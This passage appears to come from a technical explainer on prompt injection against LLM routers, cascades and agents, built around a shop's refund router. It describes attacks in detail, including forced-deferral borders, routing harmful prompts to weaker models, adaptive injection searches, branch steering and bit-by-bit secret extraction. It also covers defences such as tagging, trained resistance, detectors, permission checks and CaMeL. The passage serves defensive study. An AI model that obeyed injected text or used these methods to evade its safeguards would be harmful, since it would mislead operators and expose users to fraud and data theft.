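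The third aim depends on differences between the models' safeguards. A smaller or older model may answer a harmful request that the large one would refuse, so sending the request to the smaller model bypasses part of the large model's safety training. On the most easily steered router, the share of harmful test prompts that received a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Routers can also cause this problem without an attacker. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that routers sent most of a standard set of harmful prompts to the weaker model, probably because a dangerous request can look easy. A company that routes by difficulty therefore needs every model behind the router to be safe enough for any request.

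### Making a cascade doubt itself

A cascade uses the small model's confidence instead of a difficulty score that an attacker could raise. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their Forced Deferral Attack shrinks the picture slightly and adds a patterned border 16 pixels wide, which takes up about 14% of the area. The question and the picture's content stay the same.

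The attacker trains the border once and can then put it around any picture. The attacker first has the small model answer training questions about normal pictures and records its raw scores for every possible next token. Dividing those scores by a number greater than one, called the temperature, gives a less confident version of the same answer. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing the scores by 3 changes the probabilities to 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. The order of the options stays the same, but a cascade that requires a confidence of 0.8 would now pass the question on. The attacker then adjusts the border's pixels until the small model gives probabilities close to these flattened ones for the bordered pictures.

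This requires the small model's raw scores, which an attacker can get if the model is open-weight. It doesn't require knowing the threshold or how the cascade measures confidence. The border lowered all three measures that Liu and colleagues tested: the probability of the answer, the average probability of the words in the response, and the agreement among five sampled responses. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the average probability that the small Gemma model gave its answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

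With most thresholds, nearly every question then went to the large model, even when the cascade normally passed on only a small share. Blurring the image had almost no effect, while adding a written request to consider a counterargument before answering had a moderate effect. A border trained on one set of questions also worked on two other sets. Compressing the image weakened the attack but did not stop it.

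The attack also improved the answers the attacker received. In a Gemma cascade set to pass 10% of normal questions to the larger model, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 89.7% on a general image benchmark and from 40.2% to 55.1% on MMMU. The general benchmark had only 117 test questions, compared with 910 for MMMU. A border trained to make the small model as uncertain as possible, without regard for the order of its options, slightly reduced accuracy on the general benchmark compared with no attack.

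The opposite attack makes the small model answer questions it should pass on. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes a string of text that does this in a text cascade when added to the end of any query. The string still worked after the researchers replaced parts of the cascade. In the worst cases, it reduced accuracy by 64.2% with two models and 83.0% with three. The attack also lowers the company's bill, so someone monitoring only spending could mistake this for an improvement.

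### What forced upgrades cost

In the example at the start of this section, suppose a tenth of the 100,000 requests carry a gadget that always works. If these 10,000 requests are a typical mix, 2,000 would have gone to the large model anyway. The other 8,000 each cost an extra $0.019, which adds $152 and raises the bill by 32%, from $480 to $632. If the gadgets appear only on requests that the small model would have answered, all 10,000 cost more, and the bill rises to $670.

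A gadget built on a different router would add less cost, about $87 instead of $152 at the 57% average for multiple-choice questions.

The router still saves the company $1,368 a month compared with using the large model for everything, a tenth less than the $1,520 it saved before the attack. But the company may have set its prices and budget on the assumption of a $480 bill. The more a router normally saves, the larger the percentage increase in its bill. A router that sends only 5% of requests to the large model costs $195 a month, and forcing a tenth of the traffic to the large model raises that to about $376, or 93% more.

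These calculations assume that every request to a given model costs the same. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that hard requests are often longer, and give an example in which the extra length cuts a saving from 16.9-fold to 1.46-fold. An attacker can exploit the effect of length on cost by asking for long answers. At the illustrative prices Elbakoury and colleagues use, $30 per million output tokens for the large model and $1.20 for the small one, a 10,000-token answer costs $0.30 from the large model and about a cent from the small one. Ten thousand such answers would cost $3,000 instead of $120.

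### Who would bother

Subscribers who pay a flat price have the most ordinary motive, which is to get better answers to some questions at no extra charge. Many might not think of this as an attack. Somebody who pays $20 a month and sends 900 requests costs the company $4.32 at the normal mix of models and $18 if every request goes to the large one. Few people would spend half an hour searching for a gadget, but only one person has to, because the same text works on almost any question and is easy to share.

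A reseller could also profit by forcing requests to the large model. If an application charges less per query than the large model costs directly, the reseller gets that model at a discount, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. Suppose the application charges $0.01 per query. With its normal mix of models, it spends an average of $0.0048 per request and makes a profit. On each forced request, it loses a cent, and the reseller saves a cent compared with paying for the large model directly.

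An attacker who only wants to run up a company's bill has less need of a gadget, because hard questions and long answers are already expensive. The gadget helps if the company watches for unusual questions, because it sends easy, ordinary-looking ones to the expensive model. An attacker who pays one cent per request to cost the company two does little damage for the money. A free trial or a stolen account removes that expense, and the company's losses then grow with the number of requests until a spending limit stops them. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues name a company that has lost money this way. A company might not recognise the loss, because a month of forced upgrades looks much like a month in which customers asked harder questions.

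## Hardening the model and filtering its input

The shop's developer can make injection harder by giving the router less text, marking that text as data, choosing a better-trained model, and adding other models to check the input. It makes sense to apply these measures in roughly that order, because the early ones take little effort and leave less for the later ones to do.

### Removing text the decision doesn't need

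An injection can't affect a router that never receives it. The shop's router doesn't need an outside seller's product description to decide where a complaint about a late parcel belongs, so the developer can leave the description out, and the seller can't use it to divert complaints. The program can also replace free text with a fixed value, such as "delivered" or "not delivered" instead of the courier's note. Removing text makes the router somewhat less accurate on requests where that text mattered. The developer can measure the loss by running old messages through the router with and without each field.

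The next step is to remove hidden text. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, collected commands to AI systems from real résumés on the job site Indeed. The commands were all in tiny white letters. A program can discard letters that match their background or are too small to read. It can also turn the document into an image and run text recognition on it. This recovers only what a person could see, but it takes longer and introduces spelling errors.

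Web pages are harder to clean because legitimate ones also contain hidden text, such as descriptions for blind users and security codes in forms (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseSafe*). The developer should also keep the original document, because a hidden command is strong evidence of an attack and a detector that receives only the cleaned version can't find it.

Cleaning the input does nothing about visible text, the most common way to deliver an injection in Unit 42's data. A length limit doesn't help much either, because the gadgets that Zhang and colleagues tested on model-choosing routers added only about 46 characters to multiple-choice questions that averaged 482.

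### Marking the rest as data

Most chat models accept input in labelled parts. A developer can put the rules in a system message and the customer's text in a user message or a tool result, wrap that text in tags, and tell the model to treat anything inside the tags as information only. This adds a few dozen tokens per request.

Akdemir and Levy measured how much each step helps. Their program gave a model a résumé and an employer's criteria, and the model scored each criterion from 0 (no evidence) to 4. In each experiment, they added a heading about evaluation to every résumé, followed by one of ten texts repeated three times. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant drop in the share of zeros across 485 criteria. They ran 1,200 experiments, covering five OpenAI models, 12 prompts and two output formats. One format contained only the scores, and the other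 added a yes-or-no field for whether the résumé contained an attempt to manipulate the model.

Each percentage below covers 50 experiments (five models and ten texts).

| How the prompt treated the résumé | Scores only | Scores and yes-or-no field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool result, no protection | 54% | 34% |
| Tags added | 48% | 30% |
| Tags, and a warning about tool results | 40% | 24% |
| Tags, and a warning about tool results and tagged text | 30% | 14% |
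| Tags, and a statement that this résumé contains an attack | 22% | 12% |
| The same, with the statement just before and after the résumé | 12% | 12% |
| The same, in a user message instead of a tool result | 4% | 4% |

Tags alone achieved little. The wording and position of the warning mattered far more. The best warning told the model that the applicant was trying to manipulate it, whether or not this was true. Akdemir and Levy expected this to cause problems on ordinary input, but noticed only that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They didn't measure whether the warning made the scores of honest applicants less accurate.

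The yes-or-no field often helped, perhaps because it made the model consider whether there was an attack. It didn't help when the unprotected résumé was in the system message, where the attack's success rate rose from 50% to 54%. Adding a question to Jev probably wouldn't bring the same benefit. If Hume's reconstruction is right, Jev answers each question separately, so one answer can't influence another.

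The choice of model made an even larger difference.

| Model | Worst prompt | Average of all prompts | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 40% | 9.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 60% | 20.8% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 90% | 48.7% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 100% | 52.1% | 0% |

For gpt-4.1-mini, the attack success rate ranges from 100% to zero across the prompts. Akdemir and Levy report a fall from an "initial" 52.1% to zero, but 52.1% is an average that already includes the protected prompts. Each zero means that none of ten texts worked, and the same ten texts were used to choose the best prompt.

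The injected texts also varied widely in how often they worked. A plain order to ignore all instructions worked in 16.7% of experiments, while a story that the company's chief executive had personally vetted the candidate worked in 46.7%. A developer who tests a prompt only against the plain order would think it much safer than it is.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

All ten résumé texts were fixed in advance, but an attacker who knows about the tags and warnings can keep changing the text until it gets past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

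The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues all run the same loop. A program proposes several texts, scores each by how the defended model responds, keeps the best, and uses them to propose the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the texts, and in another, the program also retrains that language model after each round. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together solved every task.

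Two of the 12 defences are versions of the marking described above. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the developer's task after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's action as a credential check that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's task can't counter this, because the attacker's action appears to be part of that task.

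Later studies have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a layered defence that stopped 94% of fixed injections and 87% of adaptive ones. In one group of those adaptive attacks, the attacker received only an ordinary answer and couldn't easily tell whether the injection had worked. The shop's customers can tell more easily, because they know whether they got a refund.

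Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much money it would take. An attacker seeking a $100 refund might give up sooner. But searching for an injection that works against a decision model costs little, so a developer can't count on the expense to deter anyone.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

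A warning in the prompt relies on whatever the model already learned about whom to obey. Developers can also train that behaviour directly. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 established the approach:

- The instruction hierarchy, from OpenAI, ranks the sources of text, with the system message at the top, then the developer, the user and tool results. Training rewards the model for following the higher source when two conflict.
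- StruQ puts the developer's prompt and the data in separate parts of a fixed format. The model then trains on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.
- SecAlign shows the model two responses to the same injected input, one that obeys the injection and one that doesn't. Training makes the second more likely relative to the first.

Nasr and colleagues broke both StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Against Meta SecAlign, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Against StruQ, the adaptive attack worked in every case they tried, usually with text that imitated a system message. They attribute these failures to training on a fixed collection of attacks, which teaches a model to resist those attacks but not necessarily others.

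One remedy is to produce new attacks throughout training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. An attacker model writes injections and can test each on a defender model before submitting its best attempt. The attacker earns a reward when its attack works, and the defender earns one when it ignores the attack and finishes its original task. Both keep learning, so the attacker has to find new attacks each time the defender improves. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train the attacker as it did for the final reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

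GPT-5.6's training included the resulting attacks. In scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of the attacking model's attempts against GPT-5.6 then succeeded. On harder collections of unseen attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the collection. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested newer models in November (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). Eight teams of two AI agents, which shared notes and their best attempts, had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked when Gemini 4 Argon controlled the attacking agents.

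| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Google DeepMind's researchers switched off the separate filters that normally protect the Gemini models, so these figures measure the effect of training alone. The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When weaker Gemini models controlled the agents, Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries. A success rate measured with this year's attackers may therefore underestimate how often next year's will succeed.

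This experiment is more relevant to routers than most tests of agents, because the attacker's goal was usually harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. A model can refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it would follow other instructions hidden in data. An instruction to send a ticket to "billing" looks harmless, so a router has to ignore it because it came from the data.

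The shop's developer can't run training on this scale and has to buy a trained model. The cheap, fast models that suit routing aren't necessarily the most resistant. Gemini 3.8 Flash did far worse than Argon, and the searches against commercial decision models often succeeded.

### Whether anyone can prevent injection completely

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. OpenAI admitted much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. But the article also reports that no attack succeeded when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent in 129 scenarios. On a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model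 to date on an external test of indirect injection.

These positions are compatible because the Centre's view concerns every text an attacker could write, while a success rate covers particular scenarios and a limited number of attempts. Even if 2% of browsing attacks worked, 129 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time.

Figures for one model can also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 79% of attacks would have worked within eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some targets were easy to attack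 and others took many attempts. Assuming that attempts are independent can therefore exaggerate the danger of repeated attempts, but a developer who ignores repetition will greatly underestimate it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence held for 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary code to search each reply for the secret before sending it. A router can't be protected this way, because a wrong "allow" contains no text that marks it as wrong.

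The best current models are much harder to inject than those of 2024, so developers should use them. But a near-zero attack success rate on someone else's test doesn't justify letting the router approve account changes on its own.

### Filtering by perplexity

A detector examines a request before the router does and can block it or send it to a person. The simplest kind looks for gibberish. A small language model calculates how probable each token is, given the tokens before it, and the filter computes the text's perplexity:

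`perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over all tokens)`

where p is the probability of each token. Ordinary prose scores low because most words are fairly predictable. A gadget made of random word fragments scores very high.

Because perplexity is based on an average over the whole message, a gadget is harder to detect in a long question than in a short one. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 30, and the attacker adds a gadget of ten tokens with a perplexity of 100,000. The averages of −ln p are 3.4 and 11.5, so the whole message averages (100 × 3.4 + 10 × 11.5)/110, or about 4.14, which gives a perplexity of 63. If the question had only 20 tokens, the same gadget would raise the message's perplexity to about 450.

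Zhang and colleagues set a filter's threshold at about 224, the highest perplexity of any normal question in their data. Open-ended questions with gadgets in front averaged 331, but multiple-choice questions with gadgets in front averaged 74, and the filter caught none of the multiple-choice ones. A developer could instead calculate perplexity over short stretches of text, but the filter would then stop more questions that contain product codes, foreign names or typing errors.

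No threshold would solve the problem of fluent text, because the filter measures how unusual the wording is and an attacker can write an injection in ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues' readable openings raised the average perplexity of open-ended questions only from 49 to 52. On their main test set, the filter cut the success rate of meaningless gadgets against one router from 100% to 34%, but readable openings still succeeded 100% of the time.

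### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard to catch both kinds by comparing each new query with known normal queries. A small language model called XLM-RoBERTa turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar features. A second component takes two embeddings, along with their differences and products, and estimates whether the two queries are the same kind.

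Training uses pairs. Two normal queries, or two attacked ones, count as the same kind, and a normal query with an attacked one counts as different. Some pairs consist of a question and the same question with an attack in front, so that only the attack distinguishes them. Training reduces the combined error

`error = 0.65 × classification error + 0.35 × contrastive error`

The classification error is high when the system gets a pair wrong. The contrastive error is high when embeddings of the same kind lie far apart or those of different kinds lie close together.

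RerouteGuard compares each new query separately with four normal queries from its training data and blocks it if at least three of the comparisons show a difference. This takes about nine milliseconds. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on single queries, without comparisons, it flagged more than 85% of normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions as attacks, apparently because they differed from the open-ended questions in its training data.

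RerouteGuard's accuracy of over 99% comes from test sets in which half the queries were attacks. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, which makes false alarms more important. Zhang and colleagues give an average false-alarm rate of under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged about 4% of a separate set of 11,421 difficult but legitimate questions, the kind that most need the large model. The attack texts in the test sets were new, but the same three methods had produced the ones used in training, so the accuracy figure shows that RerouteGuard recognises new examples of known attacks.

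RerouteGuard was also tested against adaptive attacks. When the attacker could see its score and searched for gadgets that kept the score low, none got through. An attacker with full access to its internal calculations succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. However, the tests didn't adapt the readable openings, which a person could rewrite after each refusal.

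General-purpose detectors did much worse at this job. PromptGuard, which Meta trained to find injections and jailbreaks, flagged nearly every query, normal or not. Llama Guard, which looks for unsafe content, did about as well as random guessing. A recipe request with a gadget in front of it is neither unsafe nor a jailbreak, so a developer needs a detector trained on attacks against the same kind of router.

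### BrowseSafe

Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet browser, developed BrowseSafe to check web pages before a browsing agent uses them. It is a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 11,039 pages, some of which contained injections. It splits long pages into pieces and blocks the page if any piece looks hostile. Checking the pieces in parallel keeps the delay under a second, but an attack spread over several pieces could go undetected. After a block, the agent receives a notice that omits the hostile text so that the notice doesn't pass on the injection.

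On 3,680 test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84% of the attacks, and 98% of the pages it flagged contained an attack. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues chose a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, and estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% would catch significantly more attacks. PromptGuard-2 caught only about 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning caught around 80%, but took 23 to 36 seconds.

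To make detection harder, many of the benign pages in this test contained hidden fields and instructions to the reader, as real pages do. Average accuracy across more than 20 detectors fell from 90.2% on pages without such distractions to 81.2% on pages with three. Detectors found hidden injections more easily than those woven into visible text. Accuracy was 84.9% for openly worded commands and 74.6% for commands disguised as ordinary notices.

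BrowseSafe also weakened on attacks unlike its training examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.905 in the standard test. It fell to 0.863 for types of attack left out of training and to 0.788 for attacks placed in new locations. A shop would therefore need to retrain, or at least retest, its detector whenever the router starts to receive a new kind of document.

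Adaptive attacks widen the gap further. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the detectors' scores and got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful text was a short note announcing a fake company policy on rescheduling meetings, with nothing obviously harmful in it.

They also beat Data Sentinel, a detector that asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. The attack text changed the task but still let the model repeat the secret word. A model meant to classify text as positive or negative classified spam instead, with over 80% accuracy. Its output was still a single label, like a router's.

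Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Those are the attacks most organizations will receive. A detector also records who is attempting attacks.

### A second judge or a vote

If one model can be fooled, a developer might ask two and require both to agree. Suppose an attack fools each judge 10% of the time. The chance that it fools both is

`P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first was)`

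If two judges are each fooled by 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks will fool both (0.1 × 0.1). If a text that fools the first also fools the second 80% of the time, the figure is 8%, and the second judge adds very little protection for what it costs to run. Requiring both judges to approve a request also rejects more honest requests.

Judges built on similar models are likely to fail on the same attacks. They may share a base model, learn from much of the same text, or train on each other's answers, so a text that exploits a habit of one often works on the other for the same reason. Kev and the first version of Microsoft-Decision-1 both started from Qwen models, for example, so a developer who paired them might find both vulnerable to the same attack.

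Zhang and colleagues tested a vote among the four RouteLLM routers, which use different methods but were trained on the same human preferences. Gadgets that fooled the language-model router alone 86% of the time fooled the vote 99% of the time, and for the matrix-factorization router the rate rose from 92% to 99%. The vote was easier to fool than either of these two more resistant routers alone because the other routers outvoted them.

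Using models that differ more may help. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each of nine models and tried them on the other eight, where they often failed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, since an attacker then has to get past all of them at once. That should make a working attack take longer to find, but an attacker who can test messages against the whole combination can still look for one that passes every detector. Nasr and colleagues found messages that passed several detectors combined.

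### Why lies get through

None of these measures detects false evidence. Cleaning the input keeps the customer's claim that the kettle arrived broken, because the router needs it to choose a branch. Tags correctly mark the claim as data, and a well-trained model uses it that way. A detector can't tell that the claim is false, because an honest customer could have sent the same sentence.

A false statement also misleads a second judge, even one that shares nothing with the first, because both make the decision that would be right if the statement were true. In the résumé study, the best prompt stopped nearly all the injected texts, but it would not catch an applicant who listed a qualification they didn't have. Someone would have to check that with the university.

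## Limiting what the decision can do

Hardening a router makes wrong decisions rarer. The shop's developer can also make each one less harmful by limiting what happens after the router answers. A fixed set of answers seems like a good start, because an attacker who completely controls the shop's router can still only choose among four branches. Almeida argues similarly for Jev's preset answer types, writing that "the surrounding code constrains their freedom".

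### How much one choice can carry

A choice among n answers carries at most log2(n) bits of information, so one choice among the shop's four branches carries at most 2 bits. Computers usually store a letter in 8 bits, so an attacker can't get even one letter through the router in a single decision, let alone a sentence telling the next program what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this idea into FIDES, a system that tracks where an agent's data came from. FIDES ranks a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, and both below free text, which can carry an unlimited amount of information. A developer can use the ranking to exempt small answers from a rule that blocks free text, although FIDES's own evaluation did not use this option, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out.

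In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested three agents in which one model read the untrusted text and could pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list to a second model, which picked the actions. Their injections succeeded 31.7% to 98.9% of the time against the unprotected agents and never against the protected ones. Jacob and colleagues also capped the length of any list, because a long enough list of numbers can encode text.

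The argument is right about text but weaker on secrets, because an attacker can ask more than once. Suppose the developer's notes in the router's input include a six-digit discount code, and the attacker can make the router choose a branch according to the digits. Ten messages would be enough to learn the code, because ten choices among four branches can distinguish 4^10, or 1,048,576, possibilities, and there are only a million possible codes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a program labels its data to stop anything private from leaving, but sends a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Neither number is private, but the recipient learns which branch ran. The simplest remedy for the shop is to keep secrets out of the router's input.

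The argument doesn't hold for damage, which doesn't depend on the number of bits. A gate that approves payments returns one bit, and a single wrong "allow" can release as much money as the program is able to send. Small choices also add up when a program makes them in a loop. Twenty choices among four options carry 40 bits, which is only five letters of text but enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion sequences of actions. The browsing agent that a banner diverted was making this kind of choice with each click.

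### A choice is not a permission

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorisation, not of content. Karo and ToxSec draw the same line for Jev, which they consider useful for judging actions but unfit to authorise them. In code, the separation looks like this:

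`action runs = router chose it AND user may do it AND limits allow it`

Ordinary code checks the last two conditions using fields that outsiders can't write to. If an attacker controls the router completely, the first condition is always true, but the attacker still gets only what the account's rights and limits allow, which an honest customer could get by asking.

The check belongs in the system behind each branch. If it is in the router instead, another program that calls the refund system, or a bug that skips the router, bypasses the check. Narisetty and colleagues take their standard from a 1972 report on computer security, which requires that such a check run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture shop's chatbot that a customer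 talks into returning somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by limiting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's data for the whole session. Customers then have to log in, and the developer has to write and maintain a check for every branch.

Because AND joins the conditions, the router's answer can narrow what a customer may do but never widen it. By contrast, Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tools, by default lets a language model add permissions during a task, partly on the basis of what the tools return. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model by disguising a malicious action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. The disguised attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary one and 25.8% with no defence. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. This was one handwritten attack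 on a small model, so I wouldn't take it as evidence that letting a model widen permissions is safe.

Narrowing also has drawbacks. Someone who received a kettle as a gift has no order in their account, so no message they write can get them an automatic refund, and a person has to handle their request. The rule also doesn't stop attacks that aim for a refusal, such as a seller getting complaints discarded, because it permits narrowing what the customer can do.

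### The action selector

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees. The action selector is the closest to a router. In this design, a model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results of those actions.

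Text planted in a database or on a web page can't influence the model's next choice, because the model never reads what an action returns. The developer also writes every action and can make each one safe to choose by mistake. In the paper's customer-service example, the selector refers a customer who wants to change a password to the settings page, where the usual login applies, instead of changing the password itself.

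A shop's router that picks between "pay a refund" and "discard" is structured like an action selector, but the customer's message still influences the choice, and the choice has consequences. The developer has to rewrite the branches so that picking the wrong one does little harm.

| Branch | What the router's answer now does | What ordinary code checks | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic refund | Requests a refund for one order | The account owns the order and has paid for it, the shop hasn't refunded it, and the account has had no automatic refund this month | A second honest claim in a month has to wait for a person |
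| Account change | Sends a link to the settings page | The customer enters the password and confirms from the old email address | Customers who have lost access to that address need help |
| Human agent | Adds the message to the queue | The account has no other message waiting | A customer with two problems waits longer |
| Discard | Moves the message to a folder that the shop keeps for 30 days | The sender has no recent order | Some spam reaches the staff |

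These changes turn the account branch from the most dangerous of the four into one of the safest, because a thief who steers the router there gets only a link that anyone can find on the website.

The pattern's main drawback is lost flexibility. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied it to an assistant that finds and sorts files, it moved most of the work into designing the commands and lost most of the benefit of using a model. A customer-service version rejects legitimate requests that nobody anticipated. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes the same problem for agents that query databases, because developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks might need. The loss is small for a router, because its developers have to list the branches anyway.

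They also considered a looser design for the furniture shop, a gate that checks whether a question is about furniture. A customer can get past it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated one in the same message, because the gate gives a single answer for both. A selector would carry out only the listed action and ignore the rest of the message.

### Separating control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this protection to tasks that take several steps. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern from 2023. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it. Suppose a shop employee asks an assistant to deal with a customer's email. The privileged model might write:

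```
message = read_message(id)
problem = quarantined_model("broken, late or other?", message)
if problem == "broken":
    request_refund(order_for(id))
else:
    send_to_agent(id)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The privileged model never receives the email, so an instruction in it can't add a step that changes the customer's address or emails a stranger. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the second half of the design, in which CaMeL labels each value passed between steps with its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels before it calls a tool. A shop could use them to require that the refund amount come from its own database, not the email.

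Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in task success when teams of agents did multi-step professional tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner can't look at the data, so it has to predict what the data will look like, which better models do more accurately.

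The second line of the program matters most for a router because the quarantined model acts as a decision router itself when it chooses one of three answers about a stranger's text. CaMeL guarantees that the email can't add a branch, but the email can still determine which branch runs.

### Steering among approved branches

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Plans for these agents need far more branches than plans for text-based agents, including branches for routine steps such as closing a cookie notice. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it without containing any instructions.

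*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models. The paper's system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads any untrusted text. The planner lists which sites, operations and values each branch may use, and ordinary code checks every outgoing request against the list. COBRA blocked every attack in the tests and wrongly stopped four of 138 harmless cases.

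An attack counted as successful only if it broke a limit in force at that point, which makes the 0% success rate less surprising. The result shows that the planner wrote usable limits and that the code enforced them, but not that everything the limits allowed was harmless.

Narrow limits can stop attacks that broad ones allow. In one outside test, Zingrillo and colleagues first limited the agent to approved sites, and all 14 attacks that misused an approved site succeeded. In one, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and the injected text told the agent to add an access key to another project on the same site. Once the limits named individual operations, all 14 failed. The shop's refund branch should likewise have permission to request one refund for one order, instead of general access to the payment system.

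COBRA completes fewer tasks mainly because it plans without seeing the screen. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while the same model working normally completed 51.0%. A shop with four branches and a form for each would avoid most of that loss, because its developer knows in advance what every branch needs.

### What the router passes on

Many routers pass their decision to another model along with a summary or the original message. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains why this is dangerous by comparing a language model in this role with an operating system. An operating system's behaviour does not depend on the content of the messages it carries between programs, whereas a language model's behaviour may.

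Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how free text can undo the protection each agent has on its own. They asked a team of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the entry as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email.

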